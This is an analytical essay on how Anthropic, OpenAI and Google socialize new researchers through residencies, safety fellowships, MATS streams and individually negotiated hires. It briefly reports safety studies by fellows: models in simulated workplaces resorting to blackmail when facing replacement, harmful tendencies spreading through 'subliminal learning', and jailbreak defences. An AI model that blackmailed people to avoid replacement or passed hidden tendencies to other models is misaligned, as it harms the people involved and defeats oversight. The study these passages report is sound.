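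Changes in the work may partly explain the interest in experts. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes an Anthropic report in which the share of juniors among the company's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025. Hiring managers there now put more weight on autonomy and judgment than on specific technical expertise, which is close to the stated reason for the new residency. OpenAI still welcomes self-taught engineers without credentials in its 2026 listing, however, so the pattern doesn't hold for every company.

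Experts probably risk less by disagreeing. A tenured professor on a six-week placement can tell her mentor that a project is pointless and be back at her university by the end of the term, whereas a self-taught programmer who hopes for a permanent job might keep the same thought to himself. But the programmer has more time to learn how the company works, and if he gets the job, he will be there when the next project comes up for discussion. It's hard to tell which effect is larger.

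### What the job listings leave out

Job listings are most reliable on terms that a company would find hard to take back, such as pay, dates, eligibility and the legal employer. Only by comparing earlier and later versions can readers see that the requirements for STEM Fellows rose and that OpenAI's wording about permanent jobs became more guarded.

Listings also contain some evidence about selection for outlook. Anthropic's older residency sought people who cared about how machine learning affects society and about making AI safe. The preferred qualifications in OpenAI's 2026 listing include motivation to discover AI breakthroughs and their potential benefits to humanity. Applicants who worry about AI might be more drawn to Anthropic's program, and those who are mainly excited by it to OpenAI's. If so, the two groups of residents would differ before either company had socialized them.

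The standard text in companies' listings needs more care. Anthropic's listing for the STEM pilot gave an annual salary of "$1 - $2 USD" a few lines below the weekly stipend of about $3,800, and it included the usual sentence about sponsoring visas after requiring that fellows already be authorized to work in the United States. For the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, Anthropic added a warning that its policies for full-time roles do not apply to fellows.

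The listings contain almost nothing about disagreement. An ethicist might conclude, two months into her fellowship, that nobody should train a model on scored answers to moral questions. Anthropic wants fellows who are comfortable "delivering concrete results", but it is unclear whether a well-argued memo against the project would count as one. It is also unclear who would read the memo, whether she could publish it, or whether writing it would affect her chances of an extension.

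## Safety fellowships that keep participants outside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders to do safety research under mentors from their own staff. These researchers should find it easier than employees to criticize the company, unless they hope to work there. Anthropic's program is older and, according to Anthropic, has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. It has changed so much in that time that two Anthropic Fellows may have had quite different placements.

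### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic announced the program in December 2024. The company's researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and Anthropic believed that many good engineers wanted to move into safety research but didn't know how. It aimed the six-month pilot mainly at mid-career professionals.

Fellows were to receive $2,100 a week and benefits without being employees. Anthropic budgeted about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing and other research costs, and required every project to use open-source models or publicly available APIs, which let anyone pay to send requests to a company's models. Fellows met their mentors weekly to discuss research and shared a group chat with them. They could work alongside other safety researchers in shared spaces in the Bay Area or London, and visit Anthropic's offices regularly. The goal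 was for each fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper by the end of the program.

Under the rule about public tools, a fellow can test how a released model behaves when someone tries to trick it, but not whether Anthropic's managers would delay a launch because of her results. The rule also means that a university researcher could repeat her experiment without Anthropic's permission, which makes an awkward finding harder to dismiss or bury.

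### Two months, then perhaps four more

Anthropic kept the six-month maximum for the round starting in October 2025 but initially offered only about two months, with a possible extension of four more "based on how well the collaboration is going".

A fellow might suspect that a popular safety technique fails in a way nobody has looked for, spend three weeks building an experiment, and get nothing useful in the fourth. In the pilot she would have had five months left to test her idea, but in the 2025 round she had one month to show that the collaboration was going well, so it might have been sensible to switch to a safer idea of her mentor's. The criterion also covered more than results, since a fellow could produce good data and still argue with her mentor every week about what it meant.

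Anthropic asked applicants to be available for at least two months and ideally six, so many presumably had to keep four months free without a promise of work. Anthropic may have extended nearly every fellowship, in which case the lack of a promise mattered less in practice. But fellows who didn't know that would still have had a reason to be agreeable.

Anthropic dropped most of these conditions in 2026. It offered the cohorts starting in May and July four months, again with a possible extension, and it now runs several cohorts a year. It raised the stipend to $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 for four months, whereas fellows in the pilot would have received roughly $55,000 for six months.

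### From application to paper

The selection process for October 2025 mostly tested technical ability. Anthropic gave applicants a 90-minute Python coding test, a 55-minute coding interview with no machine learning, and a five-hour take-home research project, followed by a 30-minute review. It also planned to contact their references. Applicants discussed research ideas with a team lead for 15 minutes, compared with nearly eight hours for everything else. Fifteen minutes is too short to learn much about someone's views on AI, so any selection for outlook probably happened in the written application or among the people who chose to apply.

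Constellation now manages applications and interviews for Anthropic. It also runs the Berkeley workspace where many fellows work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes Constellation as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research.

According to Anthropic, its mentors then pitch project ideas to successful applicants, who choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. This gives fellows more say than OpenAI's residents, whom the company matched to teams before they arrived. But the projects have to fit Anthropic's research priorities, so fellows are unlikely to be offered one on whether anyone should be building these systems at all.

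Anthropic's fellows work from Berkeley or London, where mentors visit them, or remotely from the United States, Britain or Canada. The company has slightly loosened its rule on using public tools since the pilot. It expected the 2026 fellows to use them "primarily", which allows exceptions.

Fellows finish by producing a public output, usually a paper, and most have published something. In one project, a model that had been given a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists developed the same preference. The fellows called this subliminal learning and found that harmful tendencies could spread the same way, though only between models built on the same base. One of the mentors, Owain Evans, works outside Anthropic, so fellows can get some of their guidance from outside the company.

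Fellows can also affect what happens inside Anthropic without being employees. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic says this method became a key part of the protections for models that require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. The fellow's work changed how Anthropic pursued a goal it already had.

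### The widening beyond safety

Security was the first new subject Anthropic added to the program. In a separate listing with a January 2026 deadline, it described the program's purpose as accelerating "AI security and safety research". In March, Anthropic still titled the main listing "AI Safety Fellow" and gave the purpose as accelerating AI safety research and fostering research talent. By April, it was expanding the program "across teams", with five workstreams: safety, security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts.

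The program's stated purpose changed accordingly. Anthropic's listing for the reinforcement learning workstream describes a program "designed to foster AI research and engineering talent", a description that doesn't mention safety. Earlier applicants were a good fit if they wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, while the newer wording asks for people who want AI to be safe and beneficial for society as a whole. Someone who thinks the main danger is that hospitals will adopt AI too slowly could sincerely claim the newer motive but not the earlier one.

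A reinforcement learning fellow might build tasks that train Claude to be safer, or tasks that make it better at the fellow's own specialty. Constellation supports fellows on safety and security projects, while Anthropic directly supports those on "capabilities-focused" ones. Anthropic has said it is working to separate the applications, but for now it considers candidates for all the workstreams by default, though it asks which they prefer. An engineer who applied because she was worried about catastrophe could therefore be offered work making Claude better at designing chips. She could decline, but that would be hard if she had already told her employer she was leaving.

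The economics and policy track, which USC Viterbi lists as the Anthropic Institute Fellows, has its own application for January 2027. It pays $4,615 a week and has a workspace in San Francisco, according to a repost of Anthropic's listing. On its own page, the Alignment Science team still describes the Fellows Program as safety research, which is reasonable for its part of the program. But a fellow who improves Claude's ability to design chips is doing much the same work as a scientist in Anthropic's in-house STEM Fellowship, probably with less access to internal tools.

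### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6 as a pilot running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows get OpenAI mentors, a group of peers, a stipend and API credits. They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, but have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of work by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

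The terms of OpenAI's fellowship look a lot like Anthropic's. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), a Brazilian report on the launch, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, the same amounts as Anthropic's for 2026. It also reports that shortlisted applicants take technical tests and interview with mentors, and that OpenAI recommends working in person. The two programs' subjects overlap, although OpenAI adds ethics and privacy. OpenAI also invited social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction to apply.

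The main difference is that Anthropic tells applicants a strong performance may lead to a permanent job, while OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention one. OpenAI may still hire some of its fellows.

Critics objected to the timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow also drew attention to the timing. He and Marantz reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and another team that prepared for artificial general intelligence. They also reported that OpenAI had dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its tax filings. OpenAI had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims when The Next Web's article appeared.

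The timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. The company could hardly have found mentors, set dates and made an arrangement with Constellation in one morning, so it must have planned the fellowship earlier. It could still have chosen the day of the announcement, since reporters usually ask a company to comment on their findings before they publish.

The Next Web pointed out that the program directs outsiders towards safety questions from outside the company and doesn't restore the teams that OpenAI had closed. OpenAI had promised the superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, then dissolved it in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike (now a potential mentor for Anthropic's fellows), left. Even a good fellowship may do nothing to replace the work of those teams, because an outside fellow with $15,000 a month can build a benchmark that every lab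 uses but can't examine an unreleased model or tell anyone inside to stop training it.

According to OpenAI's timetable, the first fellows started their projects a few weeks ago. The company doesn't seem to have announced who they are or what they are working on, so only the plan can be judged for now.

### MATS streams led by company staff

MATS is an independent program that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, in groups called streams. In some streams, all the mentors work for one company. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* tentatively lists 18 mentors from OpenAI, and most fellows in the stream will work closely with one or two of them.

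These streams are a borderline case because MATS runs the program while OpenAI supplies the mentors. MATS fellows are formally further from OpenAI than the company's own Safety Fellows are, but their work may be closer to the company's. Most will work on a project that fits a mentor's ongoing research, and MATS says that overlap with a mentor's interests matters more than a broad interest in safety. Some of the example projects build tests from production data (records of real use of OpenAI's products), and others turn safety research into working tools. It is unclear whether fellows or mentors would handle the production data.

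The mentors in the MATS stream have varied backgrounds. Tomek Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute and at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, and Micah Carroll is on leave from a doctorate at Berkeley. Many mentors in OpenAI's Residency, by contrast, are former residents who learned AI research at the company. A MATS fellow is therefore probably more likely than a resident to hear how other organizations do things. The suggested projects also include conceptual work on the concentration of power, which could easily lead a fellow to criticize AI companies, including her mentor's.

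### How the fellowships classify

The table treats the main versions of Anthropic's program separately, and its timetable row covers only the placement. Conversion is variable in every version because Anthropic doesn't guarantee offers or give a date for them.

| Dimension | Anthropic pilot | Anthropic, October 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | MATS, OpenAI stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
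| Collective / individual | Collective | Shared matching, but start dates could differ | Collective, with some exceptions | Collective | Unknown |
| Formal / informal | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Informal in method, setting unknown |
| Sequential / random | Sequential until research starts, then unknown | Sequential until research starts, then unknown | Sequential until research starts, then unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
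| Fixed / variable | Fixed | Fixed for two months, then variable | Fixed for four months, with a possible extension | Fixed | Unknown |
| Serial / disjunctive | Serial | Serial | Serial | Serial | Serial |
| Investiture / divestiture | Unknown | Unknown | Investiture, on weak evidence | Unknown | Unknown |

Some entries are "mixed" because fellows mostly work apart from the company's employees but learn by doing research. As with Google's residents, the only evidence for investiture is that fellows have a say in their projects.

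Van Maanen and Schein would expect fellows in the October 2025 round, with its uncertain extension, to face more pressure to conform than fellows in the pilot did, while Jones would expect them to face less.

But both theories are about people who join an organization, and a fellow has no role inside the company to preserve or change. She can instead accept or question the company's research agenda. A custodial fellow would accept the company's list of safety problems and its methods as the right ones, and might take both to her next employer.

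### Outside status and the hope of a job

Outside status arguably protects a fellow's judgment. She knows few of the company's secrets, so she has less to keep quiet about afterwards. She can repeat her experiments with the same public tools after the program ends. She spends most of her time away from the company's staff, and Epstein noted that this kind of distance can help a group push back.

The Berkeley workspace hosts fellows from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs. Constellation also runs its own five-month program, the *Astra Fellowship*, at its research center there. An OpenAI fellow whose mentor dismisses her concern could therefore ask another fellow whose mentor works at Anthropic or at neither company.

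Fellows have published results unflattering to their sponsor. In one project they tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces, with access to company email and sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict over goals, models from across the companies did harmful things, including blackmail. Anthropic now advertises this study on its page for applicants. The study is good evidence that fellows can report bad behavior by AI models, but much weaker evidence that they can question the company's priorities, because such demonstrations are one of the research areas Anthropic asked for. A fellow's paper arguing that Anthropic's whole approach to safety was mistaken would be a better test of that.

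The opposing argument is that a fellow who wants a permanent job will start to think like an employee before she is one. For the pilot, Anthropic looked for people who were excited about doing safety research after the fellowship, without specifying where. By the 2025 round, it also wanted them to be interested in a full-time role at the company. Fellows can realistically hope for a job there, since Anthropic has made offers to a sizeable minority of them. The mentor whose ideas a fellow might want to challenge is also the person at the company who knows her work best.

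An applicant who writes online as aarnphm had published their answers to the application form by July 2025. One question was how likely they were to accept a full-time offer from Anthropic after the program, as a percentage if possible, and they answered 100%.

An applicant who answers 100% may have wanted to work at Anthropic for years, which would be a selection effect. They may have come to want it while reading the company's research, which would be anticipatory socialization. Or they may have guessed that 100% was the answer most likely to get them in. A mentor reading the form can't tell which explanation is right.

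The same application also offers some evidence that applicants don't adopt a company's views wholesale. aarnphm wrote that the real challenge was not "preventing some hypothetical super-intelligence takeover" but making AI systems that enhance human ability and stay accountable. This was surprisingly frank, given that the program wanted people motivated by catastrophic risk. It is only one application, but it shows that a person can be certain they want the job and still openly disagree about its purpose.

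For fellows who want to work at Anthropic, the second argument seems stronger as a claim about their behavior than about their beliefs. Choosing a project the mentor likes and keeping a doubt out of a weekly meeting are sensible ways to get an offer. It is much less certain that their beliefs change too, since a person can act agreeably for four months without changing her mind. A fellow with a secure university post has little reason even to act agreeably.

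OpenAI's fellowship might eventually offer a comparison with Anthropic's, because OpenAI didn't advertise it as a route to a job. If fellows' views shift because they hope for a job offer, OpenAI's fellows should move less towards their sponsor's views than Anthropic's do. The comparison would be rough, since the companies attract different applicants and some OpenAI fellows will hope for a job anyway. Even the simpler question of whether these programs work seems to be unanswered. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 of them, including MATS and Anthropic's, complains in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that the field funds talent programs on a large scale without knowing.

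Sharing a building with fellows from rival programs also counters a company's influence only on questions where the companies differ. Anthropic and OpenAI both favor experiments on existing models, and both intend to keep building more capable ones. A fellow in Berkeley could talk to people from every program there, turn down every job offer, and still leave assuming that safety research consists of such experiments.

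## Individually negotiated hires compared with cohort entrants

Fellows and residents mostly accept the same terms as everyone else in their program. Someone hired individually can ask for different terms, and some of these could protect her from the pressure to be agreeable that a fellow hoping for a job may feel. Several people who joined OpenAI, Anthropic or Google outside the cohort programs have written publicly about doing so, but only a few describe what they negotiated.

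### What a recruit can bargain over

Organizational researchers use the term idiosyncratic deal, or i-deal, for a voluntary, individually negotiated agreement that gives one employee non-standard terms and is supposed to benefit the employer too. The two sides may make the agreement before the job starts or years later. Rousseau, Ho and Greenberg warned in *I-deals* (2006) that coworkers may respond badly unless certain conditions hold, and Rousseau calls coworkers the "most interested third parties" in her book on the subject. For example, a member of a safety team who has to wait a month for approval to publish an essay has reason to care if a teammate can publish freely.

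A researcher joining an AI developer can bargain over her role, manager, salary and equity (shares or options that usually vest, or become hers in stages, over several years). She can also negotiate which of her writings the company will review before publication, whether she can keep a university post, and how long she will stay. These last three terms probably matter most for her independence, because someone who can publish and has another job to go back to can disagree with little risk.

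### Aaronson's year away from Texas

In June 2022, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, announced in a blog post titled *OpenAI!* that he was taking a one-year leave to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. His deal let him work mostly from home for family reasons, with occasional trips to San Francisco, and keep 30% of his time for his students, his postdocs and the university's quantum information center. He planned to return to quantum research when the year ended.

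Aaronson's recruitment was also personal. Readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He answered that money wasn't the main consideration and that he would need a technical question on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. A week before he started, Aaronson still had no settled project. He was considering how a system could learn safely when one wrong query might be fatal, what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how a weak agent could check a stronger one's work. These questions all suit a specialist in computational complexity, and he told a commenter that the work would be continuous with the rest of his career.

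He said fairly little about protecting his own judgment. He had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but he told readers of his blog that he would share his general thoughts on AI safety as they developed and wanted their feedback. Some people suspected that OpenAI only wanted to be able to mention his name. He replied that he couldn't prove them wrong and that his work would "have to speak for itself". His professorship probably protected him more than the blog did, because he could have fallen out with everyone at OpenAI and still been teaching in Austin the following year.

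By then, Aaronson had changed his mind about AI. In 2008 he had written a post called *The Singularity Is Far*, and for years he thought people knew too little about future AI for work on its risks to be useful. By 2022 he was optimistic about that work. He credited the beginnings of a mathematical theory, due partly to his former student Paul Christiano, who had helped start OpenAI's safety group. He gave even more credit to systems such as GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, on which researchers could finally test their ideas.

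OpenAI built both of the systems he named, so in a sense it changed his mind before hiring him. But anyone could examine that evidence, so this is rather different from absorbing colleagues' opinions. His conversations with Leike and others before he accepted the job are a better candidate for anticipatory socialization. Their open-ended interest in the problem impressed him, and he wrote that he would not have joined without it.

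### Carlsmith's terms with Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote much more about the risk that a company would change how he thinks. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, where he led a team that investigated the organization's main beliefs about AI. In November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should think and behave.

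Carlsmith and Anthropic agreed on rules for his public writing in advance. The company has to approve anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated on his plans. He still expected some social pressure, and said that being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted would be "a strong reason to leave".

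It is unclear whether this arrangement counts as an i-deal. Carlsmith spent a fair amount of time on it, but Anthropic may give other employees the same answer when they ask. In the comments on the copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk and rationality, another Anthropic employee argued at length about whether owning shares in the company biased them. That is weak evidence that ordinary staff can speak in public too. If so, Carlsmith's bargaining may have only confirmed a rule that already applied to other staff.

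Carlsmith continued to publish. His author page on the Effective Altruism Forum lists a talk on safety in December 2025 and an essay about AI systems doing philosophy in January 2026. An essay criticizing a recent Anthropic action would test the agreement much more.

The agreement covers only what Carlsmith writes, so it can't protect his beliefs from his colleagues' influence. He described people as "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they absorb the beliefs of those around them. His safeguards were that he had already published his main views on AI and would try to stay in contact with people who held different ones. He declined to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because he might learn something that justified the move. This seems right, but it makes the safeguards hard to judge from outside. If he worries less about AI in two years, the reason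 may be good experimental results or just daily contact with optimistic colleagues.

Carlsmith left an unusually detailed record of what he thought before he joined Anthropic. He thought advanced AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) than the typical person at Anthropic. He still thought the company was probably good for the world, but he was less sure than he wanted to be. He had also heard complaints of groupthink and overconfidence there, and planned to form his own opinion once he saw the culture himself.

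When a commenter on LessWrong asked why someone shaping Claude's values should own part of the company, Carlsmith replied that the financial conflict was real, but that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He said he could donate much of it, and that he also cared about his own security and helping his family. He decided to accept the equity for now and keep thinking about it. The other Anthropic employee considered equity a tiny part of their own bias compared with their social environment, a stable high-status job and the appeal of having inside knowledge. If that employee is right, a newcomer who refuses equity is still exposed to most of the influences socialization theory describes.

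### Two accounts written after leaving

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there, during which he led policy research and then advised executives and the board on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave "I want to be less biased" as one reason. He had tried to be impartial but was sure that working closely with people at OpenAI every day had biased him somewhat.

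Limits on publishing were another reason. Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but they had become too much for him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say. In his own, slightly milder account, the company had become so high-profile, and so many people reviewed its output from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. By either account, a recruit who is satisfied with her freedom to publish when she joins may lose some of it as the company grows, even if nobody breaks an agreement.

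Brundage also had a strong sense that people in the industry find it easier to feel that AGI is coming. He couldn't say exactly why, because the companies' internal systems were not far ahead of the public ones. Socialization might explain the difference, since employees spend all day with people who plan for AGI. But people who already expect AGI are also more likely to apply. Brundage himself stayed up all night writing about OpenAI when its founders announced it in 2015, more than two years before he worked there.

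He reported a clearer change of mind about forecasting. He had once told effective altruists that predicting AI's progress wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, because many good policies didn't depend on exact dates. By 2024 he thought most policymakers wouldn't act unless the situation seemed urgent. He didn't attribute this change to OpenAI, and a policy researcher at a university could have reached the same conclusion by watching legislators. His post doesn't describe the terms on which he joined, so it is evidence about the effects of a long stay but little evidence about the effects of how someone is hired.

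Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the software company Segment, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and described his entry in *Reflections on OpenAI*, published in July 2025, three weeks after he left. He had worried about losing his freedom and having a boss, and told few people about the job in case it didn't suit him. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, he learned that there wasn't one. He thanked nine teammates for "teaching me the ropes".

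French-Owen left with a good opinion of the company. He wrote that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing, and that safety got more attention than readers of the company's critics might guess. Most of the safety work he saw addressed practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, with less on AI systems that seek power. He didn't say what he had thought beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether his views changed.

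According to French-Owen, the longer people had been at OpenAI, the more they probably saw it as a research lab or a nonprofit working for good. This could reflect what OpenAI was when they joined, as well as socialization. Someone who joined the research lab of 2018 could disagree about its purpose with someone who joined the maker of ChatGPT in 2025, even if neither had changed their mind since joining. Many employees were also new, as the company had grown from about 1,000 people to over 3,000 in French-Owen's year there.

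### Tay's return and the bidding of 2025

Yi Tay left Google to co-found Reka, an AI startup, and returned a year and a half later, around the end of 2024. In *Returning to Google DeepMind*, he thanked a recruiter who had stayed in touch for over a year, former colleagues who had nudged him to come back, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had dinner with him in Singapore. He returned as a senior staff research scientist under his previous manager, Quoc Le. Few applicants to a residency can expect this much individual attention.

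Tay remained in Singapore and worked nights with colleagues in California, New York and London. In *2025 introspections*, Tay (2025) wrote that he enjoyed spending the whole year on technical work with no one reporting to him. But he and Le had often discussed starting a team in Singapore, even before Tay's return, and he decided that he had to be the one to build it. A colleague helped persuade him by saying that mentoring was rewarding. Tay now leads the Gemini team there.

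Of the changes these newcomers describe, Tay's comes closest to an innovative role orientation. He expanded his own job and gave Google a research team in a region where, in his view, nothing similar existed. But he did not question what Google was building, and he wrote warmly about pursuing AGI. His technical interests also moved from the early stage of training models to reinforcement learning and reasoning, but much of the field was moving the same way.

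By July 2025, Meta had made what French-Owen called "some big hires" by bidding for its rivals' researchers, and he thought they might help it catch up with the three leading companies. A researcher with two competing offers can refuse a clause she dislikes, because the other company may leave it out. A career changer whose only offer is a place in OpenAI's Residency has much less bargaining power.

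Pay gives a rough idea of the gap. A commenter on Carlsmith's LessWrong post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. The advertised salary for OpenAI's 2026 residents comes to about $220,000 a year. The comparison is inexact because the Anthropic figure is unofficial and may include equity, while the OpenAI figure excludes it. The most senior hires can also negotiate their rank. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* reported that Zoph, once a research scientist at Google Brain, was returning in 2026 as a vice president of research after working at OpenAI and co-founding Thinking Machines Lab.

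A researcher with bargaining power might use it to secure the right to publish, or only to get a bigger pay package. Aaronson and Carlsmith both told their readers what they could still write about, but someone who traded that freedom for money has little reason to blog about it. Public cases therefore probably make individual deals look more protective of people's judgment than they usually are.

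### The six dimensions side by side

The last column of the table covers Aaronson, Carlsmith, French-Owen and Tay. It leaves out Brundage because he doesn't describe how he entered.

| Dimension | Google's residency | OpenAI's Residency | Safety fellowships | Individual hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective / individual | Collective for the first month, then mostly individual | Collective start at first, individual by 2024 | Mostly collective | Individual for three, unknown for one |
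| Formal / informal | Formal for the first month, then informal | Informal | Mixed | Informal for one, unknown for three |
| Sequential / random | Sequential for the first month, then random | Sequential within the placement | Sequential until research starts at Anthropic, otherwise unknown | Random for one, on weak evidence; unknown for three |
| Fixed / variable | Fixed term, conversion variable | Fixed term; job decision at the end by 2026 | Mostly fixed term, sometimes with a possible extension | Fixed for one, unknown for three |
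| Serial / disjunctive | Serial | Serial | Serial | Serial for two, mixed for one, unknown for one |
| Investiture / divestiture | Investiture, on limited evidence | Investiture of skills, some divestiture of the old career | Investiture at Anthropic on weak evidence, otherwise unknown | Investiture for three, unknown for one |

Individual hires also share some of their onboarding with other people, so how collective it is differs from a cohort's only in degree. A senior scientist who joined Google in the same week as Antognini would presumably have attended the company's general orientation with him. Anthropic used to have an informal equivalent. Drew Bent, looking back on his first year there, remembered a colleague who set up a meeting with every new hire, but the company has since grown too large for this. An OpenAI resident who starts alone in March is closer to an individual hire than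 to one of Google's residents. French-Owen doesn't say whether he began alongside other new employees.

On the available evidence, individual hires learn informally, much as OpenAI's residents do. French-Owen learned from teammates while working on the product. Before starting, Aaronson prepared by carrying around a stack of papers and talking to safety researchers for a week, and he doesn't describe any training afterwards. Among the programs, Google's was the exception because it began with a month of classes.

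The sequential-or-random dimension fits senior hires badly, because many of them start in the job they are going to do. Tay was a senior staff scientist from his first day, whereas a resident has to finish a placement before becoming a permanent researcher. French-Owen is the one hire marked random. He started on an internal tool, and a merger of two teams later moved him to a seven-week sprint to build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bent reports that most people he knew at Anthropic had their roles change at least a few times in a year, so even a recruit who negotiates her role may not keep it for long.

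A fixed term can affect people differently. Aaronson planned to leave OpenAI after a year and had a department expecting him. A resident who is also on a fixed term but hopes to stay has a reason to please her mentor that he did not have. French-Owen, Carlsmith and Tay mention no timetable for their next step.

**Serial or disjunctive.** Tay returned to a manager he knew well, and French-Owen had experienced teammates to copy. Aaronson's case is mixed. He was following the path of his former student Christiano, who had already left OpenAI but still gave advice. Carlsmith joined an existing effort, but his post doesn't identify anyone doing the job he was about to do.

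**Investiture or divestiture.** Google DeepMind hired Tay, OpenAI hired Aaronson and Anthropic hired Carlsmith, each for work he was already known for. Carlsmith is the strongest example of investiture, because Anthropic hired him knowing he thought the company had a serious chance of causing human extinction. OpenAI recognized its residents only for their skills. Carlsmith's hiring shows how Anthropic received him, but not what it did with his advice.

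### What the theories make of the contrast

Jones's predictions for individual hires differ quite sharply from those for Google's first month, but hardly differ from those for OpenAI's current residents, who also start alone and learn informally. The remaining difference is that the residents go through planned stages, and French-Owen's experience is the only evidence that individual hires don't.

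In Van Maanen and Schein's theory, it matters who trains the newcomer. Returning to his old manager could have made Tay more custodial than a resident with a rebellious mentor, even though Tay had far more freedom. The two theories also disagree about how the welcome these recruits received affected them, as they do about investiture in general.

Disagreement is also a poor measure of an innovative orientation at a company that welcomes it. According to Bent, internal dissent at Anthropic is "alive and healthy" and produces some of the documents that staff praise most. A newcomer who writes a sharp memo there might be following local custom, just as one who keeps quiet would be elsewhere. The memo would be better evidence of an innovative orientation if it changed a decision, or if it questioned something that other staff don't question in their memos.

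### Seniority, money and reputation

If a survey found that individually negotiated hires were twice as likely as former residents to oppose a risky product launch, it would not show that their route of entry made them more independent, because they would also be older on average, with more savings, job offers and readers. Aaronson had a professorship, French-Owen had founded a company and Carlsmith had published a large body of work, whereas OpenAI designed its Residency for people new to the field. Aaronson would still have had his professorship in Austin to return to if he had spent his first month in classes with ten residents.

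The deal may be a result of the researcher's independence. Someone who negotiates over her right to publish probably already values speaking freely, and the company agrees because it badly wants to hire her. When she later criticizes the company in public, both the agreement and her independence have contributed. A more timid researcher with the same clause might never use it.

Savings make it easier for employees to resign, while unvested shares make it more expensive. An engineer with $2 million in savings and few shares left to vest can afford to risk her job by objecting to a launch. An equally senior engineer hired by the same recruiter may hesitate longer if she has $50,000 in savings and $2 million in unvested shares. Planning to give the money away doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest, because a higher share price still means more money for the causes an employee supports.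 Donation matching can add to this incentive. According to an employee in the LessWrong discussion, Anthropic matches relatively early employees' equity donations three to one on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one on up to a quarter.

The effect of reputation is just as hard to interpret. Readers would notice if Carlsmith quietly dropped his warnings about AI, while a resident who had never written about the subject could change her mind without anyone knowing. A well-known recruit may therefore maintain a public position whatever he believes privately. But Carlsmith also pointed out that working at an AI company changes how the public responds to a person's opinions, sometimes in ways that discourage speaking at all.

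The timing of these accounts is another problem. Aaronson and Carlsmith wrote before their first day, so they describe intentions, much as a recruitment page does. Carlsmith also showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Brundage and French-Owen wrote as they left or soon after, when they knew how things had turned out. Tay wrote both on his return and a year later, but mostly about his research, his health and his team. None of them gives matching before-and-after accounts of what he thought of the company's aims.

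Anthropic's new residency for senior people may eventually allow a fairer comparison, because it admits professors and founders on partly standard terms. A professor who joins through it is much closer to Aaronson in age, savings and outside options than a typical OpenAI resident is. But professors would still choose between the routes, and one who valued her independence strongly might turn down the residency and try to negotiate her own terms.

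## What participants have said about how their views changed

Few participants in cohort programs have described their views both before and after joining an AI developer, and such accounts are about as rare among people hired individually. Several participants say they changed their career plans or came to accept a technique they had doubted. Reports that a program changed someone's mind about the employer or the risks of AI are much harder to find.

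### What counts as a reported change

A convincing report of a changed view includes what the person used to think, what they think now, roughly when they held each view, and why they believe they changed. Suppose a resident writes at the end of her year that her lab is careful about safety. She may have thought so when she applied. If she adds that she arrived expecting the lab to be reckless, readers know her view changed. If she also says she changed her mind in the third month, after watching a team delay a release, they can start to judge whether the program contributed. Her explanation could still be wrong, since people don't always know what persuaded them. Her earlier view is also better evidence if she wrote it down at the time than if she is recalling it later.

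People report changes in their technical beliefs, their career plans, their opinions of their employer, and their beliefs about AI risk and what to do about it. Opinions of the employer and beliefs about risk bear most directly on whether a newcomer accepts a company's aims. For example, a physicist can learn that large neural networks work better than she expected without changing her mind about whether a company should build them.

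### Technical beliefs

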